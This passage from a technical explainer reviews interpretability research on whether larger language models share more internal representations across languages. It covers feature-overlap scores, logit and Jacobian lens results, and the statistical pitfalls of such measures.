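In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune a production model to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Haiku has been through both stages, but 18L has only been pretrained, so fine-tuning could account for some of the difference in overlap.

The descriptions of the two models don't include their parameter counts or the mix of languages in their training data. Without the parameter counts, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much larger Haiku is or how quickly sharing would grow with size. The language mix matters at least as much, because a model trained on more Chinese has had more opportunity to connect Chinese words with concepts learned from English. If Haiku's training data had more Chinese, the comparison would show a similar pattern even if parameter count had no effect.

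The dictionaries also differ: Haiku's has three times as many features, and on average more than two and a half times as many are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues also used a higher penalty on active features for larger Haiku CLTs, but kept the penalty constant for 18L. The overlap score depends on which features a dictionary contains and how readily they activate, so some of the measured difference could come from the dictionaries. The baseline corrects for some of this, since a dictionary with more active features should also produce more accidental overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

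Lindsey and colleagues note that their methods give only a lower bound on how far a model generalises. A dictionary may split one concept into several features, such as one for each language, even if the model uses them for the same computation. IoU would count these as different features and would not detect the shared computation.

This means both models probably share more across languages than the scores show, but the true difference between the models could be smaller than the measured one. For example, if the measured overlap is 0.24 in one model and 0.15 in the other, the true values could be 0.30 and 0.28. The difference could also be larger than measured if Haiku's bigger dictionary splits more of its concepts by language.

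Even with identical dictionaries, two models would be too few to establish a trend. Bogdanov and Huang found very large differences in overlap between open models of about the same size, so a difference between two models can easily have causes other than size. Anthropic's models are probably more alike than those are, but testing the effect of size would require several models trained on the same text. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the comparison as evidence that sharing increases with scale, but later conclude more cautiously that general representations are linked to a model's capabilities.

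### Later work on Claude

Anthropic's interpretability team did not announce a repeat of the size comparison with newer models in any post it published between March 2025 and July 2026. In September 2025 the team used the overlap score again to study the effect of text length. Other work has examined how newer Claude models represent language, but has not measured whether larger models share more across languages.

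The most relevant example is Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, which the accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains. Before scoring the tokens, the Jacobian lens multiplies the latent by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final latents at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the latents that tends to make the model produce that token at some point.

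Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

In Haiku, by contrast, replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Those features detect the language of the prompt in the early layers, whereas the Jacobian lens finds directions linked to particular words, such as the name of a language. A model may therefore represent "Spanish" as a concept it can reason about, but use other information to keep writing in Spanish. Replacing its representation of the concept would then change its answers to questions about the language, but not the language it writes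 in.

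## Does the overlap between languages grow with size in open models?

Open models allow a fairer test than Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models, because researchers can compare several sizes from one family and other people can check the results. The results so far are mixed. Newer models show more overlap between languages than older models of about the same size. Within one generation, some measures of overlap rise with size and others stay level.

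### Newer models of the same size

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted neurons, defined as single rows or columns of a model's parameter matrices, rather than features from a trained dictionary.

For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German), the researchers took 1,000 sentences of web text and looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changes the model's computation on every sentence. Fewer than 1% of neurons usually pass this test. A neuron is shared if it passes in all six languages, and the study's first measure is

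shared neuron ratio = |N_shared| ÷ (average of |N_exclusive| over the six languages)

N_exclusive contains the neurons that pass the test in a given language but are not shared by all six. "Exclusive" is a loose name, since a neuron that passes in five languages still counts as exclusive in each of them. The ratio also exaggerates changes in overlap. If 100 neurons pass in each language and 50 are shared, the ratio is 50/50, or 1. If 60 are shared, it is 60/40, or 1.5, so a 20% increase in shared neurons raises the ratio by 50%.

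The second measure compares how much the two groups matter. Chen and colleagues set a group of neurons to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts text. For each language they calculated

Imp = (ΔPPL_shared / |N_shared|) ÷ (ΔPPL_exclusive / |N_exclusive|)

language-agnostic score = log(1 + average Imp)

If the average shared neuron matters as much as the average exclusive one, Imp is 1 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Removing the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity, so the test picks out neurons the models depend on.

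The study's best-known result is a correlation of 0.92 between the shared neuron ratio and multilingual ability, as measured by maths problems and exam questions in several languages. This is an average over groups of models from the same series and of similar size, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models in each group are from different generations but have nearly the same number of parameters, so the correlation can't show an effect of size. There are also at most three Qwen models in a group. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.92 or higher about one time in eight, although this is unlikely to happen in several groups at once.

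The study's evidence on the effect of size within one generation is thinner and mixed. Throughout the Qwen1.5 series, which runs from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, removing shared neurons did about as much damage as removing exclusive ones. In the Qwen2.5 series, over the same range, removing shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. In these two series, newer training therefore mattered far more than a fourteenfold difference in size.

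In Llama 3, however, the language-agnostic score is low for the 1B model, medium for the 3B and high for the 8B. The 1B and 3B models come from a later release (Llama-3.2) than the 8B (Llama-3.1), so their lower scores aren't due to their being older.

Chen and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a model's shared neurons have already learned most of what they can. They tested this by training these three models further, updating only the shared or only the exclusive neurons. In the 3B model, updating the shared neurons raised maths scores by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. For the 8B model, they recommend updating the exclusive neurons, which raised scores by 4.0 points. But updating the exclusive neurons also worked better in the 1B model (4.2 points against 3.1), where their interpretation implies that the shared neurons had the most left to learn.

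A neuron that matters for every one of 1,000 varied sentences is also unlikely to represent a concept as specific as smallness. It may instead do general processing that all text requires. The two measures are therefore better evidence that newer models share more of this general processing between languages than that they share more concepts.

### How many layers does sharing need?

Harrasse and colleagues studied much smaller models, using features instead of neurons. They trained models with 68.5 million and 177.6 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. They then trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on these models and on Llama-3.2-1B, and gave each feature a multilingual score:

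H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_5 log p_5) ÷ log 5

where p_1 to p_5 are the proportions of the feature's active text sequences that are in each language. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and a feature active in only one scores 0. If it is active equally often in two languages and never in the others, it scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. For each layer, the researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

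In the 177.6M model, the average is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output. Every mix of training data gave this pattern, including the one without English, where the average peaks in layers 5 and 6 of 12. Llama-3.2-1B also has the pattern, apart from a jump in the last layer that may come from how its CLT was trained.

The 68.5M model has no such peak, and all its layers have similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before a shared middle develops. Depth is a more specific explanation, since this model has only 4 layers. In the 12-layer models, Arabic words are often split into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 mostly recombine them. A 4-layer model that had to do the same would have almost no layers left between processing the input and producing the output. The training text may matter too,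 because the smaller model was trained on simple synthetic stories and the larger one on web pages.

Beyond that minimum, the study doesn't show whether sharing grows. It compares where the curves peak, and their heights would be hard to compare because the CLTs for the two smaller models have 32 features for every number in a latent, while the one for Llama has only about 4. The score also doesn't depend on what a feature represents, so a feature that responds to full stops in all five languages counts as fully multilingual.

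### Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters

Google's Gemma 3 is a much better model series for studying the effect of size. It comes in five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, and Google has released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for all of them under the name Gemma Scope 2.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used them to study Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other leaves every word unchanged, but the two versions have no tokens in common. Karne took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the features active at the last token. Each SAE had 65,536 features, and the results are averages over three or four layers per model:

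| Texts compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Serbian paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Serbian paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentence, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
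| English paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated English sentence | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

(The Serbian figures for paraphrases and unrelated sentences are averages over the two scripts or the two directions.)

When the same sentence is written in both scripts, the overlap rises with each increase in model size. Karne concludes that larger models represent meaning more independently of script. But when the wording changes as well, the overlap stays at about 0.47 at every size. Karne suggests that larger models become better at matching content across scripts but more sensitive to word choice, and that the two effects cancel out.

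The smallest model has an IoU of 0.42 for unrelated sentences, and a paraphrase in the other script adds only 0.07 to this baseline. In the largest model, a paraphrase adds 0.26. Measured by this gain over the baseline, sharing across scripts more than triples, with most of the growth below 4 billion parameters. All of the growth comes from the falling overlap between unrelated sentences.

The other rows suggest that some of this growth comes from larger models being better at Serbian. In English, the gap between a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence is about 0.28 or 0.29 at every size. In Serbian, within a single script, it grows from 0.13 to 0.29. The smallest model distinguishes Serbian paraphrases from unrelated sentences poorly, so it has little Serbian meaning to share between scripts.

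Larger Gemma models seem to lose less when the script changes, even allowing for their better knowledge of Serbian. The gap across scripts is a little over half the gap within a script in the 270M model, and about nine-tenths of it in the 27B model.

Still, Serbian written in two scripts is one language, with the same words in the same order. A model could match the two versions by learning which letters correspond, but that wouldn't help it match the English "small" with the French "petit".

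Karne's later study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, does compare different languages. It measures the overlap at every layer between 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, so the language, script and wording all differ. In Gemma-3-27B, the average IoU is 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and it peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne repeated the measurements on the 1B and 12B models and found the same overall pattern, with noisier curves for the 1B.

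This is the closest match to Anthropic's test in a true size series, and Karne reports no increase with size. Karne included the smaller models to check that the pattern wasn't peculiar to the 27B model, so a modest increase is still possible, but a large one, such as the doubling Anthropic reported, should have stood out.

The baseline also changes differently with model size in the two studies. In the Serbian experiment, the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts falls from 0.32 at 1B to 0.21 at 27B. In the later study, the baselines are nearly identical at 1B, 12B and 27B. That study used smaller dictionaries (16,384 features) with only about 10 to 20 features active at a time, and included every layer. The falling baseline, which produces much of the apparent growth in the Serbian experiment, may therefore depend on the choice of dictionary or layers.

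### Toxic text in Qwen3

Overlap scores usually include every active feature, whatever it responds to. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, instead looked for features connected with one concept, toxic language, in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 13 languages, the researchers collected 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless texts and scored every feature at each layer by

Δ = P(active on a toxic text) − P(active on a harmless text)

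They kept the ten features with the highest scores in each language and calculated the IoU between these short lists.

Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related languages, especially European ones. The researchers describe the overlap as somewhat stronger and more stable in the 8B model. They also used the features they found in English to detect toxic text in the other languages. This worked better in the 8B model too, though Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic remained difficult.

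The researchers selected these features for what they respond to, so the result is better evidence about a shared concept than a count of all active features. But it covers only two sizes and one concept. The SAE for the 8B model also has twice as many features, and the 8B model may simply know the less common languages better. By contrast, Bogdanov and Huang found very similar results for the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3.

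### Neurons and attention heads in older models

Researchers were counting neurons by language before SAEs were available for many models. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared four sizes of BLOOMZ, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers did not find a difference in how the four models shared neurons between languages, but they warn that the range of sizes may be too narrow for a reliable result.

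Several other neuron studies include more than one size but don't answer the question:

- *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) covers all three sizes of Llama-2, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) covers Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B. Both count neurons or features that are specific to one language.
- *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) looks at fixed numbers of neurons for each language, such as the top 1,000, in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2.
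- *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) measures the overlap between languages in BLOOM at 560M and 7.1B, mainly to follow how it changes during training.

The number of shared neurons can't be inferred from the number of language-specific ones, because both can grow together. If a small model has 100 of each and a larger one has 200 specific and 300 shared, the number of specific neurons has doubled, but the shared proportion has also risen, from 50% to 60%.

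*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* provides stronger evidence, because it tests which parts of a model affect the answer. The researchers asked models for verb forms using pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject, such as "I" and "he". They applied activation patching to one attention head at a time and measured how much this restored the correct verb ending. This produced a map for each language of the heads that matter. They then measured sharing by correlating the maps of two languages in the same model.

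The researchers repeated this on five sizes of BLOOM (560M to 7.1B), three of Qwen2 (0.5B to 7B) and two of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). In some families the maps became more alike as size increased, while in others the similarity levelled off or changed little. Similarity also didn't reliably rise with accuracy in a language. This is some evidence that larger models' better command of a language doesn't explain every increase in similarity, at least for verb endings.

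### The size comparisons side by side

| Study | Family and sizes | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 7B | importance of shared neurons relative to exclusive ones | about level |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Llama-3.1 8B | language-agnostic score | up |
| Harrasse and colleagues | own models of 68.5M and 177.6M, Llama-3.2-1B | multilingual score of features by layer | middle peak missing only in the smallest |
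| Karne | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | IoU, same Serbian sentence in two scripts | up |
| Karne | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | IoU, Serbian paraphrase in the other script | level, but up relative to the baseline |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Gemma 3, 1B, 12B and 27B | IoU, English and Russian | no increase reported |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | IoU of the top ten toxicity features | slightly up |
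| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | shared fraction of active features | about level |
| *Sharing Matters* | BLOOMZ, 0.56B to 7.1B | shared neurons | no clear pattern |
| *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* | BLOOM, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, 0.5B to 9B | similarity of attention-head maps | up in some families, about level in others |
| Peng and Søgaard | Llama-2, 7B, 13B and 70B | alignment of nouns with English | generally up, but 13B best on one version |

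None of these comparisons found a clear fall in sharing as models get larger. For both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, some comparisons found an increase and others did not, so whether sharing appears to grow depends on what researchers measure as well as which family they choose. Increases are also easier to find when the smallest model is very weak in the language, as Gemma's 270M model is in Serbian.

The range of sizes is also limited. The only model in the table with more than 27 billion parameters is Llama-2-70B, in Peng and Søgaard's noun test. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models.

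## Do larger models rely less on English in their middle layers?

Larger models rely less on English in their middle layers in some model families. Lim, Aji and Cohn found in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that middle-layer representations resemble English in smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, but shift towards the language of the prompt in the largest ones. They concluded that larger models move away from the representation shared across languages and do more of their processing within each language.

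Lim and colleagues' result is compatible with the overlap studies, where sharing rose with size or stayed level. They measured which language a latent resembles, and a latent can become less English-like without becoming less shared.

### Multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5

Lim and colleagues tested Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B and Qwen 2.5 at 3B, 7B and 32B. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions that exist in parallel translations:

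- Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 languages.
- mMMLU tests knowledge and problem solving in 15 languages.
- mHellaSwag tests common sense in 10 languages, using machine translations.

At every fourth layer, the researchers applied the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues had looked only at the token that begins a one-word answer, but these answers can be whole phrases. Lim and colleagues therefore combined the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and adjusted for its length. They did this for the answer choices in the prompt's own language and again for their English translations, then calculated

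log ratio = log [ p(answers in the prompt's language) / p(answers in English) ]

If the answers in the prompt's language have a probability of 0.02 and the English ones 0.04, the log ratio is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A negative value means the latent looks more like English, and a positive value means it looks more like the prompt's language.

In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the ratio favours the prompt's language in the early layers, English in the middle and the prompt's language again at the end, roughly as in Llama-2. In Gemma 27B, the prompt's language overtakes English at layer 22 and stays ahead. Qwen 7B and 32B show a similar trend.

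Size can't be the only cause, because Qwen 7B has fewer parameters than Gemma 9B but appears to rely less on English in its middle layers. Llama-2-70B is larger than any of these models, and its middle layers also appear to rely on English. The training data probably matters. For example, Qwen 2.5's developers fine-tuned it on instructions in many languages and say it supports 29.

Another problem is that the task lists the answer choices in the prompt's language, so the model has just read those exact words but not their English translations. A model that copies well from its prompt could favour the words it has just read for that reason alone. Bayazit and colleagues found that copying tasks give a stronger signal for the prompt's language than tasks where the model has to come up with the word. If larger models copy better, copying could explain some of the shift away from English. Lim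 and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers also examined the latents without the logit lens. They plotted the latents for 50 Belebele questions in many languages along the directions in which the latents vary most. In Gemma 9B, the languages form separate groups in the early layers, mostly come together between layers 18 and 38, and split by script at the end. In Gemma 27B, they come together only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then form tighter groups by language. Qwen 3B and 32B differ in a similar way. These plots are the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion, since copying a phrase from the prompt wouldn't obviously produce them.

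### Does moving away from English make answers worse?

Lim and colleagues also used two metrics to measure whether a model gives the same answers in different languages. Consistency is the correlation between a model's rankings of the answer choices in two languages. Positive transfer is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one language that it also answers correctly in another. If a model gets 60 questions right in French and 45 of those right in Thai, positive transfer from French to Thai is 45/60, or 0.75.

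Qwen 3B answers 52% of the Belebele questions correctly on average, with a consistency of 0.28 and a positive transfer of 0.60. Larger models are more accurate, but the researchers write that consistency and transfer improve little for the increase in size. (A caption in the study goes further and calls the larger models' predictions less consistent.)

Within each model, the researchers then compared languages. Those with a higher log ratio, meaning less resemblance to English, tended to have lower accuracy, consistency and transfer. The correlations between log ratio and consistency in Qwen 2.5 were:

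| Questions | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| mMMLU | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

On two of the three sets, the link is weakest in the largest model. Lim and colleagues suggest that a larger model can store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language, so it loses less when it relies less on English.

These correlations don't show that moving away from English makes a model worse. Poor knowledge of a language could both keep that language's latents apart from English and lower the model's scores in it. Yoruba fits this explanation because its latents stay apart from those of the other languages throughout Gemma 9B, and its scores remain poor as models grow. The pattern across languages also reverses across model sizes, with the larger models looking less English and being more accurate.

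A steering experiment tests the causal claim more directly. For each language, the researchers took 50 questions and averaged the difference between the latents for the English version and the other version:

v = average of [ h(English question) − h(same question in the other language) ]

They added γ·v to the latent at the last token of new prompts. A positive γ pushes the latent towards English, and a negative one pushes it away. In Gemma 2B, pushing towards English made the answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones, with the best accuracy at a γ of 2 to 3. Pushing away from English made the answers diverge and lowered accuracy. On Belebele, low-resource languages (those with little training text) written in the Latin script gained most.

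So a small model does better when its latents look more English. The effect was weaker in larger models, and in Qwen 32B, steering sometimes increased consistency but reduced accuracy on mMMLU and mHellaSwag. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models may have little room to improve, or that their latents may be organised in a way that adding a single vector can't exploit. The experiment works best in the models that still rely on English, and it provides little evidence that large models are worse off for relying on it less.

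### Which words pass through English?

Multiple-choice questions show little about how a model writes. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four large models continue sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent had appeared in the latents.

When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the nouns "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared first in English in the middle layers, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" didn't. More generally, nouns and verbs often pass through English, while prepositions and articles rarely do in Llama and Aya-23-35B. The method can't show whether a word passes through English if it is spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch.

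The models differ considerably. These are the results for Mandarin, where shared spelling is not an issue:

| Model | Languages the study lists in its training data | Words that pass through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that models trained on more languages may depend less on English, which fits the order of the table exactly. But they point out that French and German are well represented in the training data of both Mixtral and Llama, and Mixtral still uses English more in those languages. They therefore suggest another explanation, that smaller models may pass through English more often because they have less capacity for separate representations.

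The evidence that model size affects reliance on English is weak. Aya uses English least, but it has half as many parameters as Llama. Mixtral is smaller than Llama only in the number of parameters it uses for each token, about 39 billion out of about 141 billion. Training data explains the order of these four models, each from a different developer, better than size does.

Whether Gemma-2-27B relies on English depends on the task and the measure. It passes through English more than the other three models here, but it is also the Gemma model that Lim and colleagues found moving towards the prompt's language. Both findings can be right because the methods measure different things. Schut and colleagues look for the English word among the words they decode from the latents, even if another language is more probable at most layers. Lim and colleagues compare average probabilities at each layer,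 for answers that are already in the prompt.

Training can also change which layers English appears in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared Qwen-3 with Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese, and found that Qwen-3 shifts to English in earlier layers than the other two do.

English hasn't disappeared from the middle layers of more capable models either. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer, "大". When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" ("long"), so the English-looking directions helped produce the Chinese answer. This is only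 one prompt, and Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, but the result makes it less likely that models generally move away from English as they get larger.

### Reasoning models

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave maths problems in 11 languages to three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B, 14B and 32B), which are based on the same Qwen 2.5 family that Lim and colleagues tested.

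To find out how much a model works out internally, the researchers cut off its written reasoning at different points and made it answer at once. They then calculated a latent reasoning score:

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

where a(r) is the model's accuracy after seeing a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the answer was already written down. If accuracy is 0.5 at every point and the answer is already visible in a fifth of the correct cases, the score is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. On grade-school problems, the scores rose with size in every language:

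| Language | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

On competition problems, no score was above 0.06, so this kind of early answer is mostly limited to easy questions. Some of it is also memory. When Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without any written reasoning and changed one number, the model still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. (Around a tenth of these changes left the correct answer the same, so the true rate of memorisation is somewhat lower.)

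The score doesn't show which language the latents resemble, so the researchers also used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank from layer to layer. Within each model, the curves for all 11 languages are very similar, which shows that the answer emerges at similar depths whatever the language. That could happen if the languages share the computation, or if the model runs separate computations that reach the answer at similar depths. This test can't show whether the model favours English words, because the answer is a number written the same way in every language.

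In larger models, the answer tends to become visible in the intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at using concepts that languages share. Lim and colleagues studied models in the same family and drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of size. Neither study measured shared concepts directly.

Liu and colleagues also compared latents for the same problem in English and in other languages. In the 32B model, latents for high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to the English ones than latents for Telugu or Japanese were. German latents were almost as close to English when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly, so the similarity doesn't come merely from reaching the same number.

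The researchers call this an English-centred pathway, but the result also fits a pathway that belongs to no language and that the well-represented languages all use. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so English is as close to German as German is to English. The researchers don't report whether the similarity to English grows with model size.

### Less English-like doesn't mean less shared

Schut and colleagues proposed that a latent might be the sum of a concept and a language:

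h(capital of Canada, asked in English) = h_Ottawa + h_English

h(capital of Canada, asked in Dutch) = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

If so, a mixture of the two latents should still contain Ottawa in full, and only the language should be mixed. With mixed latents, answer accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two original languages, as the equations predict. The models also tended to answer in English.

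A toy example like the earlier one for "sweet" shows how this could make a small and a large model look different. Suppose each latent has two numbers, one for the concept of largeness and one for language, and that the English token "big" is (1, 0.5) and its Chinese counterpart "大" is (0.8, −0.5). These numbers are invented for illustration. Now compare two latents from a Chinese prompt, one in a small model and one in a large model:

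| | Latent | Score for "big" | Score for "大" | Probabilities | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 3.20 | 69% and 31% | −0.8 |
| Large model | (4, −1.5) | 3.25 | 3.95 | 33% and 67% | +0.7 |

The logit lens decodes the first latent as English and the second as Chinese, so by Lim and colleagues' measure, the large model no longer relies on English. But the concept coordinate is 4 in both models, so the large model could share the concept between languages just as fully as the small one, having only added information about which language to use.

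The overlap between languages could even grow at the same time. Suppose an English and a Chinese prompt each activate 6 features in a small model, 4 of them shared. The IoU is 4/8, or 0.5. In a larger model, each prompt activates 12 features, 9 of them shared, and the IoU is 9/15, or 0.6. Each language now has 3 features of its own instead of 2. If these unshared features strongly favour words in their own language, the latents will look less English even though the overlap has increased.

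The reverse is possible too: as Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment showed, a model can look English without sharing a concept.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the apparent language of a latent is a poor guide to what it contains. He, Shen and colleagues fitted two versions of the Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B, one on English text and one on Chinese text, and applied both to the same latents. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English version gave "London" and the Chinese version gave "伦敦" (London).

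To see what the two readings had in common, He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's token vectors into features. The same feature contributed most to both "London" and "伦敦". At the layer of that example, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of 80 prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both readings on 75%. Across the four layers tested, the same feature contributed most to both readings in 44% of the cases where the top tokens differed. The plain logit lens that Lim and colleagues used isn't fitted to any text, so it doesn't have this problem. But it also shows only the highest-scoring words, which can differ even when the features behind them are the same.

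The toy example can therefore explain why the log ratio rises in larger models even when languages share concept representations as much as before. It can also explain why steering towards English helps these models less, since changing the language coordinate won't improve the answer if the model already represents the concept.

It doesn't fully explain the separate groups in Gemma 27B. A larger language coordinate would push the languages apart on a plot, since the plot shows only the directions with the most variation, but so would separate concepts for each language. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by subtracting each language's average latent and checking whether translations of the same question then lined up, but their plots alone don't settle the question.

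A model often answers the same question differently in different languages, and this is the hardest result to reconcile with a fully shared concept. If the concept coordinate were the same in every language and later layers used only that coordinate to choose an answer, the answers would match. Either the concepts differ somewhat between languages, or later layers use them differently depending on the language, and both would limit sharing. But small models are inconsistent too, even though their middle layers look English, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that a larger model has abandoned a shared representation.

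## Could the measured growth be an effect of the measuring method?

Some of the measured growth could come from the method. Two unrelated texts activate some of the same features by chance, and how many depends on the dictionary and the length of the texts. Other similarity scores go up when latents get wider or when a model has more layers. These factors often change with model size, so a score can grow even if the languages share no more than before.

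### The chance level of IoU

Suppose a dictionary has *N* features and every text activates a random fraction *q* of them. Two unrelated texts then have q²N active features in common on average, and 2qN − q²N features are active in at least one of them. The expected intersection over union (IoU) is therefore about

chance IoU ≈ q²N ÷ (2qN − q²N) = q ÷ (2 − q)

Some studies count a feature as active if it responds anywhere in a text, which makes *q* grow with length. If a feature has a probability *p* of being active on any one token, its probability of being active somewhere in *T* tokens is

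q = 1 − (1 − p)^T

This treats tokens as independent. Real features tend to be active on several tokens of the same text, so *q* grows more slowly in practice. These examples show how much the chance level can move:

| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Tokens in each text | Share active anywhere | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 100 | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 500 | 39% | 0.25 |
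| 100,000 | 200 (0.2%) | 100 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 200,000 | 100 (0.05%) | 100 | 4.9% | 0.025 |

A fair comparison of two models needs texts of the same length and dictionaries that activate the same share of their features on each token. A share of 0.1% is realistic for small dictionaries. In Karne's English–Russian study of Gemma 3, about 0.06% to 0.12% of features were active at a time.

The dictionaries for Claude are much sparser. Ameisen and colleagues trained several for Haiku, with 300,000 to 30 million features. If each had 100 active features per token, Haiku's chance IoU for texts of 500 tokens would be about 0.08 with the smallest dictionary and 0.001 with the largest. The largest dictionaries for Haiku and the smaller 18L activate similar shares of their features per token (0.0008% and 0.0009%), so their chance levels would both be about 0.002. Purely random overlap therefore can't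 explain the difference between the two Claude models.

### Ratios, differences and a better correction

If neither of two models shares anything between languages, but their dictionaries give chance levels of 0.05 and 0.10, the second model will appear to share twice as much as the first. Anthropic's "more than twice" figure for Haiku could reflect this effect if it doesn't account for chance levels.

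Subtracting the baseline solves this problem but can introduce another, because a model with a high baseline has less room to score above it. Suppose model A scores 0.30 with a baseline of 0.05, and model B scores 0.45 with a baseline of 0.25. The raw ratio makes B look 1.5 times as good, while subtraction puts A ahead, by 0.25 to 0.20. Dividing by the remaining room gives

corrected score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

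which is 0.26 for A and 0.27 for B, so there is hardly any difference between them.

For Karne's Serbian paraphrases in the other script, the corrected score rises from 0.12 in the 270M version of Gemma 3 to 0.33 in the 27B version, so the growth above the baseline remains after this correction. For English paraphrases, the corrected score falls from 0.43 to 0.36. If the dictionaries alone made scores rise with size, the English score should have risen too.

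### Features that are active on almost everything

The formula for chance overlap assumes that all features are equally common, but they aren't. In Karne's Serbian experiment, unrelated sentences in different scripts had an IoU of 0.42 in the smallest model. For equally common features to overlap that much by chance, 59% of the dictionary would have to be active on a single token, which is impossible in a sparse dictionary. Most of this baseline must come from features that are active on a large share of all texts.

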